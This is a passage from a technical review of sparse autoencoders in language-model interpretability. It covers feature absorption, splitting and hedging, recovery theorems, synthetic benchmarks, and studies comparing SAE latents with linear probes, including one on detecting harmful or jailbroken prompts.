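Dorrell derives conditions that hold at any local minimum of squared error plus an L1 penalty. He lets the latents take any non-negative values, not only those an encoder can compute, and makes no assumption about how the data were generated.

When dogs and labradors have separate latents, subtracting a small multiple $\varepsilon$ of the labrador latent from the dog latent and adding $\varepsilon a$ to the labrador atom, where $a$ is the dog atom, leaves the output unchanged. The penalty falls, because on a labrador text the dog latent drops by $\varepsilon$, while rescaling the longer labrador atom to length one raises its latent by only about $\varepsilon^2/2$. Continuing to $\varepsilon = 1$ gives full absorption. If the two atoms have cosine $c$ instead of being perpendicular, the first small step lowers the penalty by about $\varepsilon(1-c)$,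 which is positive unless the atoms are identical.

The general condition compares the atoms' directions with the values the latents take. Write $w_j$ for the atoms, $h_j$ for the latents and $\tilde h_j = h_j/\text{mean}(h_j) - 1$, which is −1 whenever latent $j$ is off. For every latent $d$,

$$-(w_1\cdot w_d,\ \dots,\ w_m\cdot w_d)\ \in\ \text{convex hull of } \{\tilde h \text{ on inputs where } h_d = 0\}$$

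The list of negated cosines between atom $d$ and all the atoms must be a weighted average of the normalised codes that occur while latent $d$ is off. For two latents whose atoms are at an angle $\theta$, this means that while latent 1 is off, latent 2 must sometimes be at or above $(1-\cos\theta)$ times its average value, and sometimes at or below it. If the labrador latent fires only with the dog latent, it is always zero while the dog latent is off. The condition can then hold only if $\cos\theta = 1$, which would make the two atoms the same.

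This rules out a perfect hierarchy but gives little information about how much recall the parent loses. For perpendicular atoms, the two-latent condition requires only one labrador text on which the dog latent is inactive and the labrador latent is above its average, so a dog latent with a recall of 0.999 could satisfy it.

Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE trained on one layer of GPT-2 small, a language model, using web text. He found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents. He did find violations when he applied the same SAE to French and German Wikipedia, to computer code or to other layers of the model. On French Wikipedia, for example, a latent for French loan words fired on every input that activated a certain grammatical latent. An SAE can therefore fail the test, but one that passes may have anything from slight to severe absorption.

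### Classes with stable latents

Mutually exclusive categories are much easier to keep. Let category $j$ make up a fraction $q_j$ of the inputs, and let a fraction $q_0 > 0$ belong to no category. Dorrell shows that one latent per category satisfies the condition exactly when, for every $k$,

$$\sum_{j\ne k} q_j\,(1 - w_j\cdot w_k) \le 1$$

Perpendicular atoms always satisfy this, because the sum is then $1 - q_0 - q_k$. For the code to be stable whatever the atoms' directions, $q_0$ plus the smallest $q_k$ must be at least ½. This is stricter than requiring each category to be off half the time. If ten equally common categories cover 90% of the data, each is off 91% of the time, yet some arrangements of their atoms are unstable. For ten equally common categories to be stable in every arrangement, at least 44% of inputs must belong to none of them.

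Many classification data sets have no inputs outside the classes, so $q_0 = 0$. Perpendicular atoms then fail the condition, but each class can still have its own latent. Suppose $K$ equally common classes have perpendicular activations of length one. An SAE can set the decoder's offset to the overall average and point each atom from there to a class. The strength required of each latent is then only $\sqrt{1-1/K}$, which is 0.71 for two classes and 0.95 for ten. These atoms form a regular simplex, as the class averages do under neural collapse, and they satisfy the condition exactly.

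A very common class may have no latent that fires for it. Suppose the data vary only in whether a concept is on, and it is on in 70% of inputs. The penalty is lowest if the offset represents the common case and a latent fires on the other 30%. A one-latent probe can still detect the class by giving this latent a negative weight. For a variable with many values, Dorrell finds that with a small penalty, the best code uses one latent if the variable is at its minimum more than half the time. Otherwise it uses two latents with opposite atoms, one for values above the median and one for values below.

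### Splitting in very wide dictionaries

Adding latents can make splitting worse. If an input uses two atoms with different directions, a new atom pointing in the input's direction reconstructs it equally well with a smaller sum of latent values. Repeating this for every input leads to a dictionary with one latent per data point, which Dorrell shows is a global optimum when latents are plentiful. He also proves that every local minimum is global if there are at least $N(N+1)/2$ latents for $N$ data points, which is about 500 billion latents for a million activations.

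If several data points lie on the same ray from the offset, one atom can represent them all, so fewer latents suffice. As the penalty shrinks, the best offset approaches the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data. With a larger penalty, points close to the offset need no latent.

In this limit, a class keeps a single latent only if all its activations lie on one ray. Texts about tennis also contain other concepts, and each mixture of concepts gives a different ray. The tennis class is then a union of rays. If it consists of 100 equally common rays, the best single latent has an F1 of only 0.02.

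Dorrell concludes in his paper that splitting continues indefinitely as the dictionary grows, but says in his conference abstract that it can stop. The two statements are compatible because splitting stops when every ray has an atom, but varied activations may have almost as many rays as data points.

### Too few latents, or too few active at once

Narrow SAEs have the opposite problem. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, cite earlier work showing that correlated concepts distort narrow dictionaries, which Chanin and colleagues call feature hedging. In the dog example, suppose the SAE has only one latent for both concepts and no L1 penalty. The atom with the lowest error is $(2a+b)/\sqrt{5}$, which has a cosine of 0.89 with the dog direction. Its average squared error on dog texts is 0.2, half the error of the atom $a$.

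Dorrell's condition on reconstruction errors gives a similar result with an L1 penalty. If an SAE has a dog latent but no labrador latent, and labradors appear only in dog texts, the dog atom must tilt towards the labrador direction.

The hedged latent still fires on every dog text and no others, so its F1 is 1, but it could fail on texts outside this pattern. For example, "Labrador" is also the name of a region in Canada. If the model used the same direction for both meanings, a text about the region would activate the latent at half the strength of an ordinary dog text. A threshold of zero would wrongly classify that text as a dog text, though a well-chosen higher threshold would exclude it.

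Peng and colleagues describe how the code changes as an SAE devotes more latents to a family of concepts. They call an atom that combines several concepts a molecule. Suppose a parent concept always occurs with exactly one of two equally common children, and the three concepts have perpendicular directions and independent strengths distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. Without a penalty, the errors are as follows.

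| Latents for the family | Allowed to fire at once | What the latents represent | Squared error | Best F1 for the parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | a mixture of all three concepts | 0.221 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | the parent mixed with each child | 0.083 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 2 | two mixtures that both fire on the whole family | 0.055 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2 | the parent and each child | 0 | 1.00 |

The parent loses its latent only in the second row, where the limit on active latents is too strict. Adding a third latent would not restore a full hierarchy under that limit, because if one latent fired on every member of the family, no child latent could fire alongside it.

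*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studies the effects of setting the sparsity limit incorrectly. According to Peng and colleagues, this line of work found that a wrong limit produces correlated atoms, and it suggests checking how close the atoms are to perpendicular when choosing the limit. In the second row, the two atoms share the parent direction and have a cosine of 0.5, while the three correct atoms have cosines of zero with each other. This check assumes that the true directions are nearly perpendicular, which may not hold for related concepts.

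### Finding the direction without the firing pattern

The hedged dog latent has the right firing pattern but the wrong direction. In the absorption example, the dog atom points exactly along $a$, but its latent misses 40% of the class. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* (2026) states that, in general, recovering the firing pattern does not imply recovering the direction, or vice versa. It reports that the two coincide under special conditions, such as when a single concept dominates each event or when the learned directions form a regular simplex.

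According to the paper, merging and splitting can be properties of the objective itself, whereas absorption arises because latents are learned in sequence. Latents learned earlier change the error left for later ones to fit. The same process can produce different solutions from different random seeds.

Suvorikova and colleagues prove a similar separation between two SAEs that both reconstruct perfectly. Two latents can have identical atoms but never fire together, as when an SAE splits a class between them. They can also have perpendicular atoms and always fire together, with proportional activations.

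They measure the similarity between a broad latent and one of its fragments as the cosine between the two latents' values across inputs. If a fragment carries a share $s$ of the broad latent's total squared value, the similarity is $\sqrt{s}$. If every case has the same strength, a fragment that covers half of a class therefore scores 0.71, although its F1 for the class is only 0.67. This affects the method of Peng and colleagues, who matched latents by correlation and also used a cut-off of 0.7. For on/off latents, a fragment covering half of a class would pass their test if the class made up less than about 4% of the inputs.

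The encoder also limits which classes a latent can match. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) studies how the choice of encoder determines which concepts an SAE can extract. A ReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary. So does a JumpReLU latent, which outputs zero below a learned threshold and leaves larger values unchanged. If the activations for "cold", "lukewarm" and "hot" lie in that order on a straight line, neither latent can fire on "lukewarm" alone.

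TopK can do this because its latents compete. If the three activations are at (1, −1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), one atom can point at each. When only one latent may fire, "lukewarm" activates the middle latent, and the other two activations each activate an outer one. However, doubling an activation's distance from the offset doubles every latent's reading, so the same latents fire. Whether a TopK latent fires therefore depends only on the activation's direction from the offset. If "mild" and "severe" lie along the same ray from the offset, only a threshold on the latent's value can separate them.

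*Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes* describes this limit more generally. Even if the ideal code has a latent for the class, a one-step ReLU encoder can reproduce that latent only if a linear function followed by ReLU can approximate the rule for when the latent should fire.

### Recovering parents and children together

Peng and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion about hierarchies. Their recovery theorem for ordinary concepts excludes pairs in which one concept implies the other, so they prove a separate result, Theorem 3, for families of one parent and two children. It assumes that:

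- Each input activates the same number of families, and each active family contributes its parent and exactly one child.
- Each child has at least a fixed chance of being the one that appears, and no family always brings another with it.
- The strengths vary as freely between 0 and 1 as in the theorem for ordinary concepts.

The requirements on the dictionary and its loss carry over from that theorem, but $p_i$ and $T$ now refer to the prevalence of families instead of single concepts. An SAE with $m$ atoms then recovers the firing patterns of all three concepts in every family with

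$$p_i \ge C\,T(\lfloor m/3 \rfloor)$$

The division by three appears because each family needs three atoms. If prevalence follows a power law with exponent 2 and $C = 1$, a dictionary with 10,000 atoms is guaranteed to recover the 57 most common families. As with the theorem for ordinary concepts, the true value of $C$ could be far larger.

Theorem 3 does not promise to recover directions. If a child with strength $z_c$ occurs only with its parent, whose strength is $z_p$, then

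$$z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p + \mu z_c)\,a_p + z_c\,(a_c - \mu a_p)$$

for any $\mu$. When $\mu$ is positive, both latents still fire on exactly the right inputs. But if the directions are perpendicular and $\mu = 2$, the learned child atom has a cosine of only 0.45 with the child's true direction.

To test whether large SAEs recover both levels, Peng and colleagues used three sets of labels: the first letters of 200,000 English words, the countries and continents of 69,182 cities, and the biological classification of 123,495 species. For each label, they chose the best latent and threshold on half the data and measured F1 on the other half. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average F1 was highest in an SAE with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. For the cities, they had to embed questions such as "what continent is Paris in", because otherwise no SAE could reliably detect the continent.

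For some labels, the parent's F1 fell and then rose as the SAE grew. The table shows how this happened for words beginning with "a", using Gemini embeddings. It gives the recall of the best latent for that letter on words with each of four beginnings.

| Latents in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
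| 131,072 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

In the SAE with 2,048 latents, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" fired on 78–89% of the words with those beginnings, while the general latent did not fire on most of them. The largest SAE had a general latent and a separate latent for each of the four beginnings. Its atoms for two-letter beginnings were nearly perpendicular to each other, with a median cosine of 0.008. The median was 0.144 in an SAE with 32,768 latents, which suggests that this smaller SAE had mixed the general direction into the specific atoms.

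The number of active latents also changed, from 32 in the two smaller SAEs to 128 in the largest. When Peng and colleagues raised this number in smaller SAEs to match the largest, the dip disappeared. The return of the parent latent therefore cannot be attributed to width alone, and they suggest that too strict a limit on active latents may be the main cause of splitting. However, raising the limit in the Gemini SAE with 4,096 latents reduced the share of atoms with a match in every larger SAE from 73% to 59%.

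### How far the two accounts conflict

In Dorrell's result, an optimal dictionary never contains a latent that fires only when another does, while in Theorem 3, a good dictionary recovers parents and children together. The two results concern different objectives. Dorrell's includes an L1 penalty, while Peng and colleagues minimise squared error with a fixed limit on active latents.

In the identity above, absorption is the case $\mu = -1$, where the parent latent becomes $z_p - z_c$ and the child atom becomes $a_c + a_p$. If both strengths are 1 and the directions are perpendicular, the sum of the latents is 1.41 for $\mu = -1$, 2 for $\mu = 0$ and 3.41 for $\mu = 1$, so an L1 penalty pushes towards absorption. Squared error is the same in all three cases, so without a penalty they are equally good under the objective, unless the limit on active latents is so strict that freeing one is useful.

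The assumption about strengths matters just as much. The code with $\mu = -1$ needs $z_p \ge z_c$, because latents cannot be negative. Theorem 3 allows a child to be far stronger than its parent, so exact reconstruction rules out every negative $\mu$. If the strengths are always equal, full absorption is possible.

When the parent and child strengths vary independently, an L1 penalty still causes some absorption. Suppose the SAE has one latent for the parent and one for the child, and both strengths are uniform between 0 and 1 on inputs that contain the child. Tilting the child atom towards the parent by a small angle of $\phi$ radians reduces the penalty by about $\lambda\phi/2$ on each such input and adds about $\phi^3/12$ in squared error. The best tilt is therefore about $\sqrt{2\lambda}$, and the parent latent is inactive on a fraction of about $\phi/2$ of these inputs. With $\lambda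 = 0.01$, the tilt is about 8 degrees and the parent latent is inactive on about 7% of the inputs that contain the child. Both figures shrink towards zero as the penalty does, so with a small penalty the parent latent can satisfy Dorrell's two-latent condition and also have an F1 close to 1, which is all that activation recovery requires.

For an SAE with one latent available for each concept, the cases compare as follows.

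| Objective | Parent and child equally strong | Strengths vary independently |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | Full absorption | Slight absorption if the penalty is small |
| Fixed limit, high enough | No preference | Both firing patterns recovered |
| Fixed limit, too strict | Absorption or splitting | Splitting |

The remaining disagreement is about what happens as SAEs grow. With an L1 penalty, using spare latents to split features further always lowers the loss, because one atom per ray incurs a smaller penalty than several atoms per input. With a fixed limit on active latents that is high enough, exact reconstruction leaves no error for further splitting to remove. Peng and colleagues' experiments all used TopK, so they support recovery under a fixed limit but do not test Dorrell's prediction for L1.

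It is also unclear which column describes language models. A word either starts with S or doesn't, so the strengths of "starts with S" and "is the word *short*" may rise and fall together, which would favour absorption. How strongly a text is about dogs and how strongly it is about labradors could vary more independently. Measuring these strengths would require knowing the true concepts, so for now the practical check is to measure a latent's recall separately on each known subtype of the class, as in the table for words beginning with "a".

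## Experiments on data with known features

Experiments on artificial data, where researchers choose the concepts, can help explain why an SAE misses some of them. These experiments repeatedly show that an SAE can have low reconstruction error and still recover the concepts poorly. Their findings are less consistent about the cause, which can be the training objective, the encoder, the dictionary or a lack of data.

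### A test with unseen combinations

Barin-Pacela and colleagues generated activations $x = Az$ with random directions and no noise, so the linear representation hypothesis holds exactly. Each input has $k$ active concepts, with strengths drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The label depends only on the first concept and is 1 when that concept's strength is above 0.5.

When the first concept is on, the other active concepts all come from the first half of the list in the training data and from the second half in the test data. In training, any concept from the second half therefore indicates that the label is 0, and a classifier that relies on this will miss positives in the test. The split deliberately breaks the assumption in Peng and colleagues' Theorem 1 that every set of $K$ concepts occurs together.

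The study compares these methods:

- A linear probe on the activations.
- SAEs of four designs: ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and matching pursuit.
- Sparse coding with a learned dictionary (DL-FISTA). FISTA is an algorithm that finds each input's code separately, by repeatedly adjusting it to lower the squared error plus an L1 penalty. DL-FISTA alternates between finding codes this way and improving the atoms.
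- Sparse coding with the true dictionary, which they call the oracle.

They measured accuracy with a logistic probe on each method's codes. To measure recovery, they matched latents to concepts one to one, computed the correlation between each pair's values across inputs, and averaged these correlations. They call this average the MCC. It evaluates codes, whereas the MCC in *SynthSAEBench* compares atoms with true directions.

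With 100 concepts, ten active at once, 47 dimensions and at least 1,000 training examples, DL-FISTA reached 88% accuracy on the unseen combinations. The linear probe reached 68%, and all the SAEs did worse than that. Guessing would give 50%. The oracle, which uses the true dictionary, reached about 97% at every size from 50 to 10,000 concepts, so the activations contain the information the classifier needs, and sparse coding can extract it even from new combinations. This result does not show that the true dictionary can be learned from the activations.

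### Swapping the encoder and the dictionary

To find out which part of an SAE fails, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept its dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. They summarise the results for 5,000 training examples as follows.

| Dictionary | How the codes are found | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Learned by the SAE | SAE encoder | 0.15–0.4 |
| Learned by the SAE | FISTA | 0.15–0.4 |
| Learned by DL-FISTA | FISTA | 0.75–0.95 |
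| True | FISTA | at least 0.95 |

(The paper's conclusion gives a lower minimum for the oracle, 0.83.) Recovery improves only when the dictionary changes, so the paper concludes that the dictionary is the main problem. The learned atoms have about the right lengths, so the error is in their directions.

This conclusion does not fit every SAE design. In the TopK SAE with 100 concepts, the encoder was weaker than the learned atoms. The atoms had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true directions, and FISTA with those atoms reached an MCC of 0.87 on unseen combinations, but only about half of the latents that the encoder activated were correct.

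The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had a different problem because their codes were hardly sparse. At the same size, they activated about 90% of their latents, or about 90 latents in 47 dimensions. Only a tenth of the active latents were correct, the same fraction as if they had activated every latent. The sparsity penalty in training was only 0.0001, so the objective did little to rule out wrong dictionaries, as in the compass example.

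The comparison also lacks a one-step encoder trained with the true dictionary, so it cannot show that such an encoder would work. A smaller experiment suggests that it might not. In an example with three concepts in two dimensions, an SAE with a layer of 256 units added to its encoder recovered familiar combinations almost perfectly but treated the unseen combination as one of the familiar ones.

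### More concepts, more data

DL-FISTA's advantage disappeared as the number of concepts grew. It beat the linear probe 92% to 83% with up to 500 concepts, but its MCC fell to about 0.3 with 10,000. At 5,000 concepts, neither DL-FISTA nor the SAEs found the right directions (cosines were roughly 0.2 to 0.35). Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that learning large dictionaries is the key open problem.

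However, they kept the number of training examples at 5,000 as they added concepts, so each concept appeared less often. The table gives the approximate number of times each concept appeared, assuming all concepts are equally common.

| Concepts | Training examples | Appearances per concept | DL-FISTA's MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10 | about 0.5 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100 | about 0.98 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5 | about 0.3 |

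DL-FISTA still did well with 500 concepts, when each concept appeared about 100 times, so much of the decline could come from too little data rather than the size of the dictionary. Chen and colleagues used their own training algorithm to recover nearly all of 4,096 concepts from 100,000 examples, in which each concept appeared about 73 times. Their data were much easier, with only three equally strong concepts per input, and met the conditions of their theorem almost perfectly.

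More data did not help the SAEs. In tests with 100 concepts and up to 100,000 examples, the MCC of the TopK and ReLU SAEs levelled off at 0.35–0.45, while JumpReLU's fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1.

Having more concepts active at once made the task harder for every method except the oracle. With 1,000 concepts, DL-FISTA beat the linear probe on unseen combinations when at most ten were active, but its accuracy collapsed when many more were active. With that many active, the best single SAE latent ranked positives above negatives hardly more often than chance.

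Barin-Pacela and colleagues also varied the number of dimensions. With $M$ concepts, $k$ of them active, the oracle's recovery became nearly perfect at about $2k\ln(M/k)$ dimensions, while the SAEs stayed at an MCC of 0.2–0.5 even with more dimensions. This threshold comes from data with 50 to 200 concepts, but it gives a rough idea of how hard other artificial data sets are.

| Data | Concepts | Active on average | Dimensions | Threshold |
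|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barin-Pacela and colleagues, main small test | 100 | 10 | 47 | 46 |
| Chen and colleagues | 4,096 | 3 | 128 | 43 |
| Cui and colleagues, concepts off 90% of the time | 200 | 20 | 20 | 92 |
| Cui and colleagues, concepts off 99% of the time | 200 | 2 | 20 | 18 |
| *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* | 3,200 | 20 | 100 | 203 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 | 34 | 768 | 420 |

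### Equal error, unequal recovery

Cui and colleagues varied $S$, the probability that a concept is off, from 0 to 1. They trained a small network to compress 200 independent concepts into 20 dimensions, then trained ReLU SAEs with 200 latents on the compressed data. As $S$ rose, the average number of concepts that activated the same latent fell, which is consistent with their theorem on extreme sparsity. But by the threshold in the table, 20 dimensions are enough only when $S$ is about 0.99 or higher. At lower values, even the true dictionary might not recover the codes, so concepts may share latents as much because of the data as because of the SAE.

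They also tested a modified SAE that gives more weight to errors on the activation coordinates that vary most. When $S$ was fairly low, the modified SAE estimated the concepts' strengths more accurately than an ordinary SAE, although the two reconstructed the activations about equally well. The experiment did not test classification.

*Sanity Checks* has a clearer example of SAEs that reconstruct equally well but recover different numbers of concepts. Its SAEs had exactly as many latents as there were concepts, and their target number of active latents matched the true average number of active concepts, so neither setting can explain a failure. When some concepts were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43% of all concepts. Three other designs had the same explained variance but recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. This agrees with Peng and colleagues' theorem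 that prevalence determines which concepts are guaranteed to be recovered.

When all concepts were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, which limits the average number of active latents across a batch instead of the number for each input, recovered three of 3,200 while explaining about 67% of the variance. *Sanity Checks* attributes the difference to TopK's stricter limit, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. TopK's success also shows that SAEs can learn thousands of correct directions even when the space may be too small, by the threshold above, to recover the codes.

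### A more realistic benchmark

*SynthSAEBench*, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, includes complications that the simpler data sets lack. About two-thirds of its concepts belong to parent-child hierarchies. Some concepts tend to occur together, and the most common concepts are hundreds of times as frequent as the rarest. Each concept still has a fixed linear direction.

They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on 200 million activations. The matching pursuit SAE, which picks its latents one at a time, had the best reconstruction but poor F1 and poor agreement with the true directions. The Matryoshka SAE scored best on both despite poor reconstruction. Its training requires the first few latents to reconstruct the activation on their own, then a larger group, and so on, which encourages the early latents to represent general concepts.

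When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same concepts into fewer dimensions, the matching pursuit SAE explained more of the variance, but its F1 fell. They suggest that it uses accidental overlaps between directions to reduce its error. This complicates the case for better encoders, because finding codes step by step works well with the right dictionary but can also make a wrong dictionary reconstruct well during training.

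When the concepts' strengths varied more, the atoms came closer to the true directions, but F1 for activation recovery fell for every design because weak activations became harder to distinguish from interference. Allowing more latents to fire raised recall and lowered precision.

The best SAE had an average F1 of about 0.88. Logistic probes trained on labeled activations averaged 0.974 for the 4,096 most common concepts. The comparison is not exact, because the SAE score is an average over latents, and several latents can match the same concept. At most a quarter of the concepts could have had their own latent.

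The linear probes did much better here than in the tests by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, partly because the labels differ. In the test with 100 concepts, reading the activation along the first concept's direction includes interference with a standard deviation of about 0.25. When the concept is on, its strength is also 0.25 from the threshold on average, so interference often changes the answer. In *SynthSAEBench*, the probe only has to distinguish a strength of zero from one of about 4 or 5, and the interference is about 0.9. The probes were also not tested on combinations deliberately left out of training.

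Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that the SAEs' failures come from their design and training, since the linear representation hypothesis holds by construction in the data. The experiment rules out a failure of that hypothesis as the cause, but it does not show whether the SAEs fail because of their design or because they have too few latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the SAEs narrow on purpose because they think SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than the model has concepts. They acknowledge that nobody knows how many concepts a real model has or how strongly those concepts are correlated, so the scores cannot predict how well an SAE will do on a real model.

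### Known attributes in a language model

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) tested SAEs on a real language model, GPT-2 Small, using a task researchers already understood well. The model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Three attributes describe each sentence: the recipient's name, the giver's name and which name comes first.

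They used these attributes to build a dictionary. For each value, such as "the recipient is Mary", they averaged the activations of all sentences with that value and subtracted the overall average to get a direction. To reconstruct a sentence's activation, they added the directions for its three values to the overall average. The model could still do the task when they replaced the real activations with these reconstructions. This supports the linear representation hypothesis for these attributes, although the setup did not guarantee that it would hold.

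They then compared SAEs with this supervised dictionary. Standard SAEs with an L1 penalty, trained on sentences from the task, also reconstructed activations well enough for the model to do the task. But when an edit could remove only one latent and add one, these SAEs were much worse at changing one attribute while leaving the others alone, so good reconstruction was not enough to separate the attributes. TopK SAEs and gated SAEs, which decide separately whether a latent fires and how strongly, came close to the supervised dictionary.

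Makelov and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an SAE with about 100,000 latents could have one for every combination of the three attributes. It could reconstruct every sentence almost perfectly with a single active latent, but no latent would stand for "the recipient is Mary".

The training data mattered too. Standard SAEs trained on general web text gave reconstructions that were less useful for the task than those from SAEs trained on task data, and they were worse at editing. In this comparison, better reconstruction on the task did come with better features, probably because the task SAEs saw the relevant attributes far more often.

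For each latent, Makelov and colleagues chose the best description of the sentences from a list that included combinations of attributes, and many latents matched theirs with an F1 above 0.8. This shows that many latents have a clear meaning, but not that every attribute value has a latent. Someone also has to identify the right attributes in advance, which is much harder for open-ended text than for these fixed-template sentences.

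Board games provide exact labels for a richer set of concepts, because the moves determine the position. Makelov and colleagues report that Karvonen and colleagues compared the SAE latents of a board-game model with features for individual parts of the board and simple strategic patterns. Makelov and colleagues are concerned that the model may not use the concepts that make sense to people. For example, if a model represented pieces as "my piece" and "my opponent's piece" instead of black and white, an SAE that recovered the model's concepts perfectly would have no latent for "a black piece on this square", even though the board state gives the correct label for it.

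## Sparse autoencoder features as classifiers in trained models

On real language models, a plain linear probe on the activations usually classifies at least as well as a probe on SAE latents. Researchers can test this with only class labels, without knowing the model's true concepts. Two large studies in 2025 found no consistent benefit from SAEs. Another group reported that SAE features classified better than the activations, but its SAE classifier had access to every token of the text, while its comparison probe had access to only one.

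### A test on 113 data sets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 two-way classification tasks, such as determining whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They ran each text through Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google, and took the last token's activation at layer 20. They then encoded these activations with existing SAEs that had about 16,000, 131,000 or 1 million latents.

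For each task, they kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic probe to only those. This tests for sparse readout, though 128 is a lot to count as "a few". The competing methods used the raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. They scored each method by AUC (also written AUROC), the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

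With so many SAEs to choose from, one of them will beat the baselines on almost any test set by luck. To avoid this, the team used separate validation data to choose the best method for each task, once from the five baselines and once from the baselines plus the SAE probes. They then compared the two choices on the test data. With up to 1,024 training examples per task, an SAE probe scored best in validation on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score was slightly lower when the SAE probes were included.

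They expected SAEs to be more useful under harder conditions.

| Condition | What they varied | Comparison | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce labels | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Best method with and without SAEs | No gain |
| Imbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | Best method with and without SAEs | No gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half the training labels flipped | Logistic regression against one SAE probe | No gain |
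| Shifted data | Test texts altered in eight tasks | Logistic regression against one SAE probe | SAE probe worse |

The last two conditions needed a direct comparison because the validation data no longer resembled the test data. SAE probes performed best on some individual tasks, and validation selected them for up to 40 data sets in some settings, but choosing them did not raise average performance. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the paper, describes the results as substantially more negative than those in an earlier write-up.

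### Why a sparse code could help with few labels

By the data processing inequality, a code cannot contain more information about the label than the activation it came from, so with unlimited labels, a classifier on the code could do no better than one on the activation. But with 20 labels, performance depends on how easily the classifier can find the relevant direction, and a good code could make this much easier.

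Suppose the class is a single concept of strength 1, present in half the examples. As in the earlier interference example, each text also has 100 other active concepts in 4,096 dimensions, which add interference with a standard deviation of about 0.16. A probe that knew the class direction would be right 99.9% of the time. A simple linear probe has to estimate that direction, for instance by subtracting the average activation of one class from that of the other. With $n$ labelled examples, half of them positive, the estimate is the true direction plus a random error whose squared length is about $400/n$. The accuracy is then roughly

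$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{3.2}{\sqrt{1+400/n}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the fraction of a standard bell curve below a given value. This is 76% for 20 examples, 92% for 100 and 99.7% for 1,000.

Suppose an SAE trained on unlabelled data has 16,384 latents, and one of them matches the class exactly. Labels are then needed only to choose among these latents, not to search over all directions. Given ten positive and ten negative examples, a latent unrelated to the class has less than a one-in-a-million chance of firing on all the positives and none of the negatives. The chance that any of the unrelated latents does so is below 2%, so 20 labels are usually enough to find the right one.

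The SAE's advantage depends on one of its latents matching the class well, and it disappears as labels accumulate. Kantamneni and colleagues found no average gain even with very few labels. Either most of their classes had no clean latent, or the classes changed the activations by much more than one concept of strength 1, which would make the direction easy to estimate without an SAE.

### New languages and new jailbreaks

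One of the shifted tasks was to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences and then in French ones. A latent that fires on mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 on the English test and 0.64 on the French. When the team translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent responded most strongly to the English version and not at all to the French one. If the model represents the phrase separately in each language, the label "mentions a living room" is a union of several concepts, and English training data can reveal only one of them.

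The probe might instead have relied on latents that correlated with the label only by accident. To check, the team asked a language model to rank eight latents by relevance, using descriptions written by another model. Keeping only the top-ranked latent raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 for living rooms and 0.052 for a question-answering task. Both gains were small compared with the losses from the shift, so accidental correlations were not the main problem.

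In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a more thorough test on one practical task, detecting whether a user's prompt has harmful intent. Their training prompts came from a set of harmful requests and a set of ordinary instructions. They disguised some of the harmful prompts with jailbreaks, texts designed to get a model to comply with a request it should refuse. They also made some harmful-looking prompts innocuous, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The shifted test set had 3,850 prompts from other sources, with different jailbreaks and innocuous rewrites.

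A linear probe on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B generalised better than sparse probes on autoencoder latents, scoring 1.0 on held-out prompts and over 0.999 on shifted ones. The best single latent was much worse and could not fit the training data. A probe on about 20 latents fitted the training data and did well on held-out prompts, but it lost accuracy on the shifted set. The team had expected a sparse probe to generalise better because it has less room to pick up accidental patterns.

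The SAEs had learned from general web text, which might have lacked concepts specific to chats. Further training on chat data closed about half the gap to the linear probe. Adding the probe's own prompts to the training mix did not noticeably narrow the gap further, and neither did resetting some latents so that they could learn something new.

Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions. These scored only 0.0018 lower than probes on the original activations on held-out prompts, but 0.048 lower on shifted ones. They conclude that the SAE discards relevant information. The reconstruction clearly loses some information, but the latents may still contain it. Because the decoder is linear, every linear probe on the reconstruction is also a linear probe on the latents, but not every linear probe on the latents can be written as one on the reconstruction. A probe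 on all the latents might therefore recover some of what the reconstruction lost.

### One token or the whole text

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*. They reported macro F1 (F1 averaged across classes) above 0.8 and gains over both activations and word counts. Their tasks included detecting toxic text, jailbreaks and unsafe instructions. They used models and SAEs from the same families as the two negative studies, so neither can explain the difference.

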